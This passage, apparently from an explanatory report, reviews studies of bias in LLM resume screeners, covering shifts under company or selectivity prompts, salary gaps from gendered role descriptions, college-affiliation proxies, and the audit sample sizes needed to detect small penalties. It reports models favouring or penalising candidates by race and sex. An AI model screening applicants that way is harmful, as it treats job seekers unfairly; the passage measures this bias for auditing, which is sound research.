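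The bound also applies only to the prompts tested. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that looked neutral in simple tests, adding a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. A stricter standard may leave more resumes close to the threshold, where a small change in score can change the decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in job advertisements led some models to favor non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalize them.

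Names are also only one kind of proxy. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave five older models male and female versions of 2,484 resumes with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. A smaller experiment varied the two kinds of cue separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap.

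A test that changed only names would therefore have missed a large part of this gap. How much of that part belongs to the proxy path is debatable, because an employer could regard being a technical lead as a qualification. The researchers assigned these descriptions by sex, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real men and women use them.

College affiliations can matter as well. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership in an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one, and the models' decisions still showed racial bias. Addresses have been studied much less. Vohra and Ravikiran varied neighborhoods only in the side-by-side comparisons, where the models judged every pair a tie, so the effect of an address is unknown. All of these tests used only text, so they don't cover photos.

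Finally, even a small penalty can affect many applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for hiring decisions includes a penalty of up to 0.5 percentage points for Black names, on a shortlisting rate of 56%. A 0.5-point penalty would mean 5,000 fewer people shortlisted per million applicants with such names. It would still be far too small to breach the four-fifths threshold, and well below the 2.1-point penalty that Keita and colleagues cite from a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to human employers.

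An auditor could feasibly detect a gap of that size by querying the screener. If swapping the name changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, she would need about 18,000 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5-point gap. Detecting a 0.1-point gap would require about 450,000 pairs.
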